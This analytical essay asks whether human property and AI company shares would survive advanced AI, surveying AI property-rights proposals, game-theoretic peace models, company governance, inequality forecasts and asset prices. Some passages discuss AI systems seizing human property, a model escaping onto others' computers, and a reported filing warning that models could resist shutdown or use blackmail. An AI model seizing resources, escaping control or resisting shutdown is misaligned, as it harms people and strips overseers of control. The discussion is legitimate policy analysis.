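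Mowshowitz quotes two similar objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of efforts to build superintelligence, compared relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that property had certainly not been robust against changes of this size in the past. History only partly supports him. Revolutions have abolished whole classes of property, but most large owners kept their legal claims where industrialisation was peaceful.

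In the thought experiment, Lermen counts what the AI would gain by taking everything, but not what it might lose. Even the Spanish found it useful to honor some Aztec claims. Assadi said on AXRP that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility after the conquest because this made Mexico easier to govern. A superintelligence that could run the world alone would need no such help, but one that depended on other AI systems might have to consider how they would react to it taking human property.

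Lermen accepts that in a world with many AI systems, they might respect one another's claims, as countries often obey international law because war would be worse for them. But he sees no reason why they would include people. Just as humans use contracts rather than marking trees as dogs do, he expects superintelligences to use some other arrangement, to which humans are not a party.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is also pessimistic, but he doesn't assume that anybody breaks the law. He compares human owners to the landed aristocracy, who entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics. They lost their dominance within one or two centuries, peacefully in many countries. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to the people who knew how to build them.

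Humans living off a more productive population of AI systems would have to take everything the systems earned to keep their share of the economy, which would give the systems a reason to unite against them. If the humans took less, the systems would accumulate capital of their own.

### Why AI systems might protect everybody's property

Assadi starts from a world with many AI systems, as Lermen does, but thinks they would protect human property if they had property rights too. He would give AI systems with lasting goals the right to earn wages, make contracts and own things. His argument then runs as follows:

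1. AI systems spend some time working alongside people and build up savings under human law.
2. Everyone works and invests more when they expect to keep the proceeds.
3. If some AI systems took everything humans own, other owners would fear that they could be next. They would invest less, and there would be less to buy.
4. Newer AI systems eventually make older ones obsolete. An AI that will one day live off its savings has the same interest in secure property as a retired human.
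5. AI systems with property therefore have a reason to protect everybody's, even that of people who produce nothing.

Assadi uses Alaska to illustrate how the fear of being the next to lose property can restrain people from taking it. Property there is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights and would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would feel their own property was safe afterwards. A restaurant owner who might lose the restaurant tomorrow has little reason to clean the floors today. His main evidence is the collapse of production under war communism in Russia.

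In the interview he imagines an economy with humans at the bottom and three kinds of AI above them, called A, B and C in order of increasing capability. If the C systems seize human property because humans no longer produce anything, the A systems will realise that the same could happen to them once B and C can do all their work. Even if C never becomes obsolete, it might still hold back. If C does 60 per cent of the work and weaker AI systems do the rest, they could respond to the seizure by striking or demanding higher wages, and C could lose more than it took.

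Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) made an early version of this argument. He compared people living among far more capable robots to pensioners choosing a country to retire to. Both would have few skills to offer, so they would mainly want neighbours who obeyed the law. Hanson thought people could be comfortable for a long time if the robots used the same law with them as among themselves.

### Whether AI systems could single humans out

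Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, doubted that AI systems would see a threat to themselves, because they could disregard the property rights of owners who produce nothing and still respect those of productive owners. Assadi replied that no AI that might become obsolete would want such a rule. He asked why people couldn't also upgrade themselves to stay useful if AI systems could always do so. Filan thought AI would be easier to upgrade, since engineers can design it for that purpose and nobody designed the human brain.

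A narrower rule that took property only from humans would be harder for Assadi to argue against. It would not directly threaten any AI, since even an AI that becomes obsolete does not become human. Assadi doubts that AI systems would divide the world into humans and AI. Most natural divisions do not lead to wars of extermination, and he thinks coalitions of people and AI systems are just as likely. In his view, denying AI systems rights would make such a division more likely, as slavery divided Haiti before the massacre of its French inhabitants in 1804.

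Past governments have often singled out one group without destroying confidence in property generally. French revolutionaries cancelled the nobles' feudal dues, but other people went on buying and selling land. In 2022 foreigners lost the use of their Russian shares while Russians kept theirs. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give an example that partly supports Assadi. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets. This made foreign merchants reluctant to trade with the Portuguese, because they could not recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. The Inquisition still lasted until 1821.

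AI systems might also have more to gain from conquest than people do. Filan pointed out that an AI could run more copies of itself on captured computers, whereas the other US states could not turn Alaska's land into copies of themselves if they conquered it. Assadi answered that computers are easier to destroy than land, so weaker systems could threaten to destroy their own data centres. He also expected the economy to keep needing small, cheap models for simple work, so a conqueror would have to build replacements for the ones it displaced.

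Filan's strongest objection is that if AI systems can make perfectly reliable agreements with one another, they might promise to respect one another's property and then take everything humans own without worrying about the precedent. Assadi thinks they will coordinate better than people but not perfectly. Even fully rational parties can hide information from each other and may be unable to commit to keeping a promise. Showing each other their code would not solve this, because nobody can easily read a neural network's intentions from its parameters. The parties could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them might secretly give it a back door.

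*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) supports Assadi's doubts. It suggests that AI systems could overcome human cooperation problems and still create more complex ones among themselves, much as adults can stop children fighting but still fight each other. This makes AI systems less likely to unite against humans. But the paper also warns that conflicts could develop faster and on a larger scale, and a war between AI systems could destroy human property without anybody intending to take it.

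Better coordination might also put AI systems so far ahead of people that they would treat us as we treat animals. Assadi argues that people don't trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer. If they could, we might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Humans can understand trade, even if they could not follow every arrangement between AI systems. Similarly, someone selling ice cream on a beach doesn't understand Amazon's software or corporate structure, but Amazon still respects the seller's property.

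Filan replied that animals do seem to understand not wanting to be killed, yet people kill them anyway. People who expect more powerful AI have a reason to set a better example, but Filan thought most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. This informal evidence suggests that fear of setting a bad precedent may be a weak motive even for those who know the argument. Assadi said that animals do not respect one another's lives either, and that he might reconsider being vegetarian.

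### Colonised peoples

Stronger societies have often taken the property of weaker ones, but Assadi argues that they rarely took everything. The royal house of Hyderabad kept its lands throughout British rule in India and lost them only in 1948. The Mongols considered turning conquered Chinese farmland into pasture until an adviser persuaded them that they could collect more by taxing the farmers.

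Assadi accepts that the British colonisation of Tasmania is a much worse precedent. Rising seas had cut the Tasmanians off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and by the time Europeans arrived they had very simple technology and no central government to negotiate with the settlers. The British killed many of them and moved most of the survivors to a small island, where disease and poor conditions killed most of the rest. He describes the Tasmanians as practically extinct, though thousands of people in Tasmania today identify as their descendants.

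He gives two reasons why AI might be different. The gap in power between the British and the Tasmanians was enormous, and the two groups had never shared a system of property. Filan thought the gap between AI and people would eventually be just as large. Assadi agreed that it could be, but expected that people and AI would have shared a legal system for a long time by then.

The history of the Cherokee in the south-eastern United States shows how little a shared system can protect its weaker members. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which he thought would let them live on a fraction of their land and give up the rest. The Cherokee adopted these methods and formed a government modelled on the American one. They had treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour against the state of Georgia. President Andrew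 Jackson pressed ahead with their removal anyway, and soldiers forced most of them out in 1838, under his successor.

Assadi thinks removing the Cherokee was irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises. He may be right, but the Cherokee still lost their land. His argument works only if AI systems act on their long-term interests, and he concedes it would fail with an AI that saw humans as Jackson saw Native Americans. Even Jefferson's plan, which Assadi considers economically rational, would have taken most of the land through a partly forced sale.

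Filan also worried about a chain reaction, because once one AI has broken the rule, others have less reason to follow it. Suppose each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property. The chance that at least one will do so is 39 per cent with 100 independent systems and over 99 per cent with 1,000. Assadi suggested that AI systems might police one another, which would help as long as the ones that wanted to stop a seizure were stronger than the ones attempting it.

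He estimates a 5 to 10 per cent risk of extinction or enslavement even if AI systems receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He worries most about a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy. It would need nobody's cooperation and could ignore the precedent. In his essay, he gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AI would rapidly improve its own software without more chips, but he admitted the data behind such estimates were very noisy. His argument should be much less reassuring to anyone who thinks a rapid takeoff is likely.

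### Peace through trade

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, also want AI systems to have property rights, but they expect trade to keep AI systems and people at peace. They begin with a game in which an AI and humanity each decide whether to attack the other. The numbers are only illustrative, and the AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
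|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. But if both attack, they get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise not to attack would not help, because no court would be left to punish the winner for breaking it.

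Giving AI systems a right not to be deleted might help, but only for certain payoffs. Salib and Goldstein calculate that an AI would need a payoff of more than 1,000 to accept working for humans instead of attacking, while humans would need more than 3,000 to keep to the arrangement. If the winner of a one-sided attack gets 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is too little to satisfy both.

They therefore propose that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI could develop a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and a court could enforce the deal. If each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, then 1,667 trades are worth more than a successful attack, and trading can continue indefinitely.

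Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and say that adding it would generally just require more rounds. But if each round is worth over 0.06 per cent less than the one before, the total never reaches 5,000, however many rounds there are. Suppose an AI thinks 1,000 times faster than people, trades with them once a day and discounts by its own subjective time. It would wait 2.7 subjective years between trades, so it would prefer trade only if it discounted the future by less than about 0.02 per cent a subjective year. The AI could trade with many people at once, and real payoffs might be very different, but waiting for slow partners could make peace less attractive to it.

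The AI also has to want something that people can provide. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could remain true even if AI became better than people at everything. A lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them herself in half an hour. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use the chips for more valuable work.

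This fails if energy is what limits the AI, because people need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. They also say their proposal can provide long-term safety only if human labour remains valuable, so it is little help to a shareholder who lives entirely off dividends under full automation. Assadi's argument covers that shareholder, but it gives AI systems a less direct reason to hold back.

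Neither proposal can rely on human enforcement indefinitely. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that humans could no longer enforce an equilibrium once AI surpassed them. In the model of *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), peace is stable only while the AI expects to do worse by fighting. If people become easier to defeat, the AI expects to gain more from fighting, so the value of peace to the AI must rise by at least as much to keep peace stable.

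AI companies' shareholders might bear much of the cost of these proposals. On AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib argues that treating AI systems as their makers' property probably makes catastrophe more likely. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) goes further and proposes giving AI systems permanent ownership of their own parameters and computing power. Companies would then lose some of their most valuable assets.

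Filan asked why anyone would build an AI that could keep its own wages. Assadi suggested that developers could train AI systems to hand over their wages voluntarily, or that the law could give developers a fixed share of the systems' earnings. Human property in general might become safer, but OpenAI stock could be worth much less.

### Losing property without a theft

Owners could also lose nearly everything through legal transactions. In a discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety* on LessWrong, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own all property. Goldstein and Salib's answer again depended on whether people could keep producing something AI systems wanted.

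Millidge calculates that even if humans lost only 1 per cent of their share of the economy to AI systems in each round of growth, they would have half their original share after 69 rounds. He thinks established owners today may keep less than half of the value from new growth. If humans lost 50 per cent of their share each round, they would have less than 1 per cent of their original share after seven rounds. Faster growth would make the rounds shorter.

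This calculation assumes that wealth moves only from humans to AI systems. If humans lost half their share each round but also received 10 per cent of the AI systems' share, through taxes or dividends, the human share would settle at about 17 per cent. Somebody would have to keep collecting that 10 per cent from systems that might be richer and more powerful than the collector.

Millidge expects people to live well for some time even as their share shrinks. But AI systems might want scarce things that people need. Suppose a company run by AI wants a pensioner's land for a data centre. Its offers push up the assessed value of her house until she cannot afford the property tax, and she sells at a fair price. Nobody has stolen from her, but other houses have become expensive for the same reason.

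Courts can cancel a contract if someone detects that one side lied, but an AI might not need to lie. In the AXRP interview, Assadi suggested simulating a possible business partner in a thousand situations to see whether the partner would commit fraud. An AI could use the same method to find the offer that a particular owner would accept. If the owner took a week to think about an offer, an AI running 1,000 times faster would have the equivalent of 19 years to prepare the next one. A longer cooling-off period would protect the owner from a hasty decision, but it would also give the AI more time to prepare.

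### Whether an AI guardian could help

Owners could use their own AI systems to negotiate, invest and spot fraud. One reader of Millidge's essay argued that the comparison with the aristocracy then fails, because aristocrats had to rely on industrialists and workers with interests of their own. If people could build AI that was both competitive and aligned to its owner, the owner would have completely loyal managers as capable as anyone else's.

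This is a good answer if the alignment is secure, though it makes Assadi's proposal less necessary. Filan pointed out that if developers can train AI systems to hand over their wages, they can probably train them to respect human property as well. Assadi replied that later systems might drift from the values of the first ones, so people would need property rights as a second safeguard. But the drift could affect guardians too. If millions of people relied on copies of the same guardian, one flaw could expose all of them at once.

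An owner would also have to decide whether the guardian could overrule them. If the guardian could only advise, another AI could still persuade the owner to ignore it, but an owner who let the guardian overrule them would keep the income and give up much of the control. Some families already accept this tradeoff in spendthrift trusts, where a trustee manages the assets and the beneficiary cannot sell or pledge the right to future payments. An AI trustee could protect the owner against persuasion in the same way and move money into new kinds of capital much faster than a human trustee.

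People with little money might not be able to afford a guardian as capable as the systems it faced, unless the state provided one. Even the best guardian could only refuse bad offers and challenge unlawful seizures. If a legislature, or an AI system that had taken over its work, cancelled the shares, the guardian would have no legal claim left to defend.

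## What a share in an AI company entitles its holder to

A share normally carries a cash-flow right, which pays out as dividends or as a higher price when the holder sells, and a control right, which the holder uses mostly to elect the board. Neither right includes command of the AI, meaning the practical ability to make a system do something or to stop it. That ability belongs to whoever trains the models, writes their instructions and has the passwords, and nobody at the company has it if the models stop following instructions.

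In an ordinary company, someone with 10 per cent of the shares gets 10 per cent of the dividends and 10 per cent of the votes. Anthropic and OpenAI separated financial rights from voting rights because their founders did not want investors to control a dangerous technology.

### Who controls Anthropic

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 created five classes of share. The public can buy only Class A.

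| Class | Who holds it | Part of the profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and employees | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Amazon, Google, other partners and Anthropic's charitable fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A holding company of the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on almost everything |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
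| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few special matters |

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' single share elects the other three. Somebody who bought every Class A share on the market could not choose a single director unless the founders deadlocked, in which case their share's votes would split in the same proportions as the public's. Anthropic warns buyers in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

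The founders' share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Class A holders could then elect the minority of directors whom the trust does not pick. But according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, so replacing all the directors would take years. The trust's power has no end date. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and expects the founders' share to last until well after the date when Anthropic expects the singularity. If so, ordinary shareholders will have practically no control during the years that matter most to the dispute over property.

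Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh investors' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against a stated public purpose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports the company's warning that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt its finances in the short, medium or long term and lower the value of Class A shares. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and not to bend to business pressure. A long delay would cost shareholders profits, but they would probably lose far more if the company lost control of its AI.

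### OpenAI and the limits of formal control

In 2019, OpenAI began capping its investors' profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their original stake, however much OpenAI came to own, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In its operating agreement, OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

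In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent and Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so investors gained a much larger claim on the company's profits without gaining control. Fortune (2026) reports that Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, argues that the conversion leaves the underlying problem unsolved. The article counts only three companies that have ever let people charged with protecting a mission override investors.

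Such guardians can have the legal right to decide and still fail to get their way. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that he was back five days later, after Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff pressured the board. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The investors had no legal power over the decision, but OpenAI needed their money and the staff's work.

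Investors may not be able to win the same way after full automation. If AI did the staff's jobs, a threat by all of them to leave would matter little, and a company that could build its own factories and data centres might not need outside capital either. The person who commanded the AI would have less reason to listen to anyone else. It is also possible that no person would be in command. CBS News reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that models could "resist shutdown" and even use blackmail to stay in operation.

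### Trammell and Patel's model

The forecast in *Capital in the 22nd Century* concerns the cash-flow right as it applies to capital as a whole, not to one company. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that the rich save more and earn higher returns than other people, so inequality keeps growing until a war or some other shock interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think this argument was wrong about the past but will be right about a fully automated future.

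Trammell and Patel argue that labour and capital have so far been complements, meaning that each is more useful when there is more of the other. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer. When the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and workers who can use one earn more. They compare this to a desert in which a few people own all the wells. If the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell but earn less from it, and everybody else benefits.

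Economists measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20 per cent more machines per worker, σ is about 2. In the standard model with a constant σ, multiplying the amount of capital per worker by m multiplies the ratio of capital income to labour income by

m^((σ − 1)/σ)

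If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and capital's share of income falls as capital accumulates. If σ is above 1, the share rises towards 1. The table starts from a capital share of one third, so capital income is initially half of labour income.

| Capital per worker grows | Capital share if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 11% | 33% | 50% |
| 100-fold | 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
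| 10,000-fold | 0.005% | 33% | 98% |

The capital share has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent as countries grew rich, because inventors kept finding ways to make each worker more productive, which offset the growth in machinery. Trammell and Patel take the steady share as evidence that the economy needs both capital and labour, much as people spend similar amounts on left and right shoes because they need both. They also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. If it did, they add, growth should have accelerated with each technological advance, because the supply of workers would not have held back the growth in machinery. Growth in frontier economies has instead been roughly steady.

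Full automation would remove the need for human labor. Each new robot would be useful no matter how many already existed, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) would rise above 1, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

The resulting inequality would depend on who owns the capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everybody has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone's savings were in the same index fund and all income came from capital, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

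But people own different things. Among the poorer half of Americans, about half of all wealth is in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house does not help build robots. Shares are much more concentrated. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, the next 40 per cent own 6 per cent and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Even if everyone within each group owned the same amount, the Gini coefficient for share ownership would be 0.90, and it must be higher because holdings within the top 1 per cent are far from equal. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95 if everybody then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, and would keep rising if the rich saved at a higher rate or earned a higher return.

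They expect the rich to earn better returns partly because the fastest growth happens in private companies that small savers cannot invest in. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. The big AI listings of 2026 have opened some of this market to small investors, but late. When the public could first buy shares in Anthropic, five years after its founding, the offer price valued the company at $1.1 trillion.

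### What the model takes for granted

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz lists the assumptions that Trammell and Patel state openly as well as those they leave unstated. The stated ones are:

- AI makes the world stable enough for fortunes to pass down the generations.
- Returns on capital are high, and highest for the largest investors.
- Machines can replace all human labour.
- Nobody redistributes much wealth for as long as the process lasts.

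Mowshowitz points out that the argument assumes the world will go on supporting human life, in addition to its unstated premises about human ownership, sensible investment and lasting respect for property. Trammell and Patel's proposed remedy also assumes that some government can impose and collect a tax on capital. Mowshowitz adds that a large inheritance tax would raise little if AI cured ageing and the rich stopped dying.

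Patel has said that he and Trammell took no position on whether property would survive. In their essay, they aim only to work out what follows if Piketty's model describes a world in which AI and capital drive growth. That is a fair defence against the charge that they predicted people will own galaxies, but it makes the essay much less useful to somebody deciding whether to buy shares, who needs to know how likely the assumptions are. Yet they also advise anyone who wants their heirs to own a noticeable part of the future to start early, take unusual risks and save almost everything.

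In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects to the economics rather than to the assumptions about property. He accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will reach 100 per cent. He sees two ways it could. Machines could be perfect substitutes for people, with σ infinite and no task left in which humans have a comparative advantage. Or σ could be finite but above 1 while capital keeps accumulating forever. In the table above, if capital per worker stopped growing after a hundredfold increase and σ was 2, workers would keep 17 per cent of income.

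Capital stops accumulating when new machines no longer earn enough to be worth buying. Albrecht supposes that savers want 3 to 5 per cent a year for putting off consumption, and a machine must also earn back the value it loses. Rapid progress increases this loss because new chips make older ones obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year, a new machine must earn at least 33 per cent a year. For capital's share to approach 100 per cent, new machines must keep earning that much no matter how many already exist.

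This condition is hard to meet today, but perhaps not under full automation. A robot factory that could build a copy of itself in a year would earn a return of around 100 per cent a year. Meeting the condition "forever" is harder, since factories also need land, energy and materials. Trammell thinks new kinds of goods might slow the acceleration, though probably not permanently. For a shareholder, Albrecht's point about obsolescence matters much more than whether the capital share ends up at 83 or 100 per cent, because obsolescence affects the particular machines the shareholder's company has bought.

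Albrecht also argues that a tax on capital would mostly hurt workers. Suppose savers insist on earning 4 per cent after tax and a government takes half of their return. They will then invest only in machines that earn at least 8 per cent before tax. Firms install fewer machines, each worker produces less, and wages fall until investors are back to earning 4 per cent. Tax treaties would stop owners from moving capital abroad, but owners could still spend their money instead of investing it.

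Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth more than it does today. Albrecht's objection is strongest during the transition, while many people still live on wages. Once wages are close to zero, they cannot fall much further, and people without capital would be better off if the government collected the tax and handed out the revenue than if it collected nothing. The objection also offers shareholders little reassurance, because it applies to investors who can still decide not to build a machine, while an unexpected tax on existing shares falls on whoever owns them that day.

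### How a shareholder can lose while AI succeeds

Competition can pass most of the benefits of AI to customers. William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, and that almost all the rest went to consumers. If AI followed that average, an AI company would have to create about $5 trillion of value a year, around 4 per cent of world output, to make a profit of $100 billion. Buyers valued Anthropic at roughly $2 trillion when trading began, so a $100 billion profit would be a 5 per cent return on that valuation.

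An average over half a century of inventions may be a poor guide to AI. A company whose models did most of the world's work, with no close rival, could keep far more than 2 per cent. Trammell and Patel think developers usually get more from a new technology than the average firm does, although most of the profit tends to go to the owners of things the technology makes more useful. Railways, for example, enriched people with goods to move more than they enriched railway owners.

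Rapid sales growth does not guarantee profits. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to almost $17 billion, but The Tech Portal reports that an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Mowshowitz reads the filing as telling investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to build better AI.

A shareholder's part of a company can also shrink as the company becomes more successful. Amodei held 3.6 per cent of Anthropic's Class A shares before the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and 3.2 per cent afterwards. He sold about one in 70 of his shares, and the rest of the fall came from the creation of new shares. This dilution will continue as the company issues employee options and other promised shares. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth $1.1 trillion counting only existing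 shares and $1.5 trillion counting the promised ones too, so someone who owns 1 per cent of the first total owns only about 0.7 per cent of the second. Dilution need not make existing holders poorer, because the company receives money or work in return for the new shares, but it does when the company sells them cheaply in an emergency.

Obsolescence is especially dangerous for a company that has agreed years in advance to pay for computing. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. This is more than 13 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. It must pay some of its largest suppliers whether or not it uses the capacity. A chip that loses 30 per cent of its value each year is worth 17 per cent of its original price after five years. If a new design made computing ten times cheaper, AI might spread faster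 than ever while Anthropic was still paying the old prices. Shareholders are entitled only to what remains after suppliers and lenders are paid.

Governments could take part of the profits through special taxes on AI, which Anthropic lists among its risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A government might also nationalise the company. In past expropriations, compensation often depended on how much influence the owners had, and Class A holders would have little. The founders and the trust would presumably negotiate, and the trustees have no financial stake. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, so the founders might care more about how the government planned to use the AI than about the price.

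Finally, the company might lose control of the AI while still legally owning it. A model that escaped and ran on other people's computers could do valuable work without Anthropic earning anything from it. An executive could secretly put the best models to work for a private venture. In either case shareholders would still own their shares, and they might find out only when the profits they expected didn't appear. Shareholders could sue the executive, at least while courts still had power over whoever controlled the AI.

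### A worked valuation

The same investor can suffer several of these losses, and the losses multiply. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone owns $10,000 of shares in an AI company, and the shares' value is proportional to the company's after-tax profits.

| What happens | Factor | Value of the holding |
|---|---|---|
| The economy's output grows 100-fold | × 100 | $1,000,000 |
| The company's share of output halves | × 0.5 | $500,000 |
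| New shares leave the investor with 60% of the original stake | × 0.6 | $300,000 |
| Taxes take half | × 0.5 | $150,000 |
| Whoever is in power honours the claim with probability 0.3 | × 0.3 | $45,000 on average |

The investor has a 30 per cent chance of ending up with $150,000 and a 70 per cent chance of ending up with nothing, so on average the investment grows 4.5-fold. But the economy has grown 100-fold, so the investor's expected share of it has fallen by 95.5 per cent. Even an investor who receives the $150,000 has a share of the economy 85 per cent smaller than before.

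Bjartur could therefore be right that the shares will probably be worthless, and buying some could still be reasonable. Trammell and Patel mention the Kelly rule, which gives the bet size that maximises the expected logarithm of a person's wealth. For a bet that returns 15 times the stake with probability 0.3 and otherwise loses it, the rule gives

0.3 − 0.7/14 = 0.25

or a quarter of one's savings. This assumes the other three quarters are safe. If the shares failed because only one company's owners lost their claims, money in a bank would still be there. If they failed because nobody any longer enforced human property claims, the bank deposit would disappear too. An investor cannot protect against that second possibility by choosing different investments, so it should have little influence on which ones they buy, though it is a good reason to spend more and save less.

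The steps also depend on each other, because if Bjartur is right about speed, old claims are less likely to survive the faster AI transforms the economy. With the other numbers unchanged, tenfold growth with a 90 per cent chance of survival would multiply the investment by 1.35 on average, and thousandfold growth with a 1 per cent chance would multiply it by 1.5. Both are worse than the middle case, so the most powerful AI possible is not necessarily best for a shareholder.

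### What asset prices reveal

Investors have money at stake, so prices might show what they expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that interest rates after inflation should rise if people expect advanced AI soon, whether it goes well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract savings. In a simple version of the standard theory, the real interest rate is

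r = ρ + x + γg

Here ρ is people's impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth in consumption per person, and γ is how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1 per cent, γ at 2 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2 per cent implies an interest rate of 5 per cent, and growth of 10 per cent implies 21 per cent.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that long-term real interest rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. Rates were low in early 2023, when they first made the argument, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. The formula would also cover a general collapse of property rights if x included the yearly chance that savers survive but lose everything. Low rates were therefore also some evidence that investors did not expect such a collapse.

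Investors may not have thought about it. A trader who foresaw an upheaval in 20 years could bet on rising rates, but might wait a decade for everybody else to agree and would have little use for the profit if money no longer mattered by then. In a later study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Surprisingly, long-term yields fell on average after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors lowered their forecasts of consumption growth, came to think extreme outcomes such as extinction or unlimited plenty were less likely, or both. They studied only a small number of releases, and other news moves bond yields too.

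Share prices are harder to interpret because good news about AI can lower them. If dividends grow in line with the economy, a share is worth its next dividend divided by r − g, where r is the return investors require and g is the growth rate. That is 33 times the dividend when growth is 2 per cent but 9 times when it is 10 per cent, because r rises by more than g. If investors suddenly expected the faster growth, share prices would fall by almost three quarters, even though dividends would soon be much higher than anyone had expected. Trammell and Patel make the same qualification, so they forecast rising dividends, not rising share prices.

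Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, suggested in *Hedging the AI Singularity* (2025) that people might buy AI shares as insurance against AI that ruins them. A high price for the shares therefore does not have to reflect optimism. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI takes over so much work that a household can consume only half as much as before, and that an extra dollar would then be worth twice as much to the household. A share that pays $10 only in that case has an expected payment of $1, but the household should be willing to pay up to about $2. The insurance works only if somebody honours the claim. If the chance of that is 30 per cent, the share is worth about 60 cents to the household.

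Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform equally badly if AI killed everyone, so the difference between their prices cannot show how likely investors think that is. The same is true if every human property claim collapses. Share prices do give some evidence of how long investors expect shares to remain valid. In the example with 2 per cent growth, about three quarters of a share's value comes from dividends more than ten years away. A buyer who was sure that all shares would be void within ten years should pay only about a quarter of the normal price, unless they expected to sell to somebody more hopeful first. Investors who paid $111.50 for a share in loss-making Anthropic evidently expected either that it would still be valid after ten years or that they could sell it before it became void.

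## How slow institutions can govern fast systems

Financial regulators have spent decades supervising software that acts far faster than they do. Trading programs react to news in millionths of a second, so no official can review a trade before it happens. Instead, exchanges and regulators decide in advance what computers should do when something goes wrong, and they learned much of how to do this from the flash crash of May 6, 2010.

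### The crash of 6 May 2010

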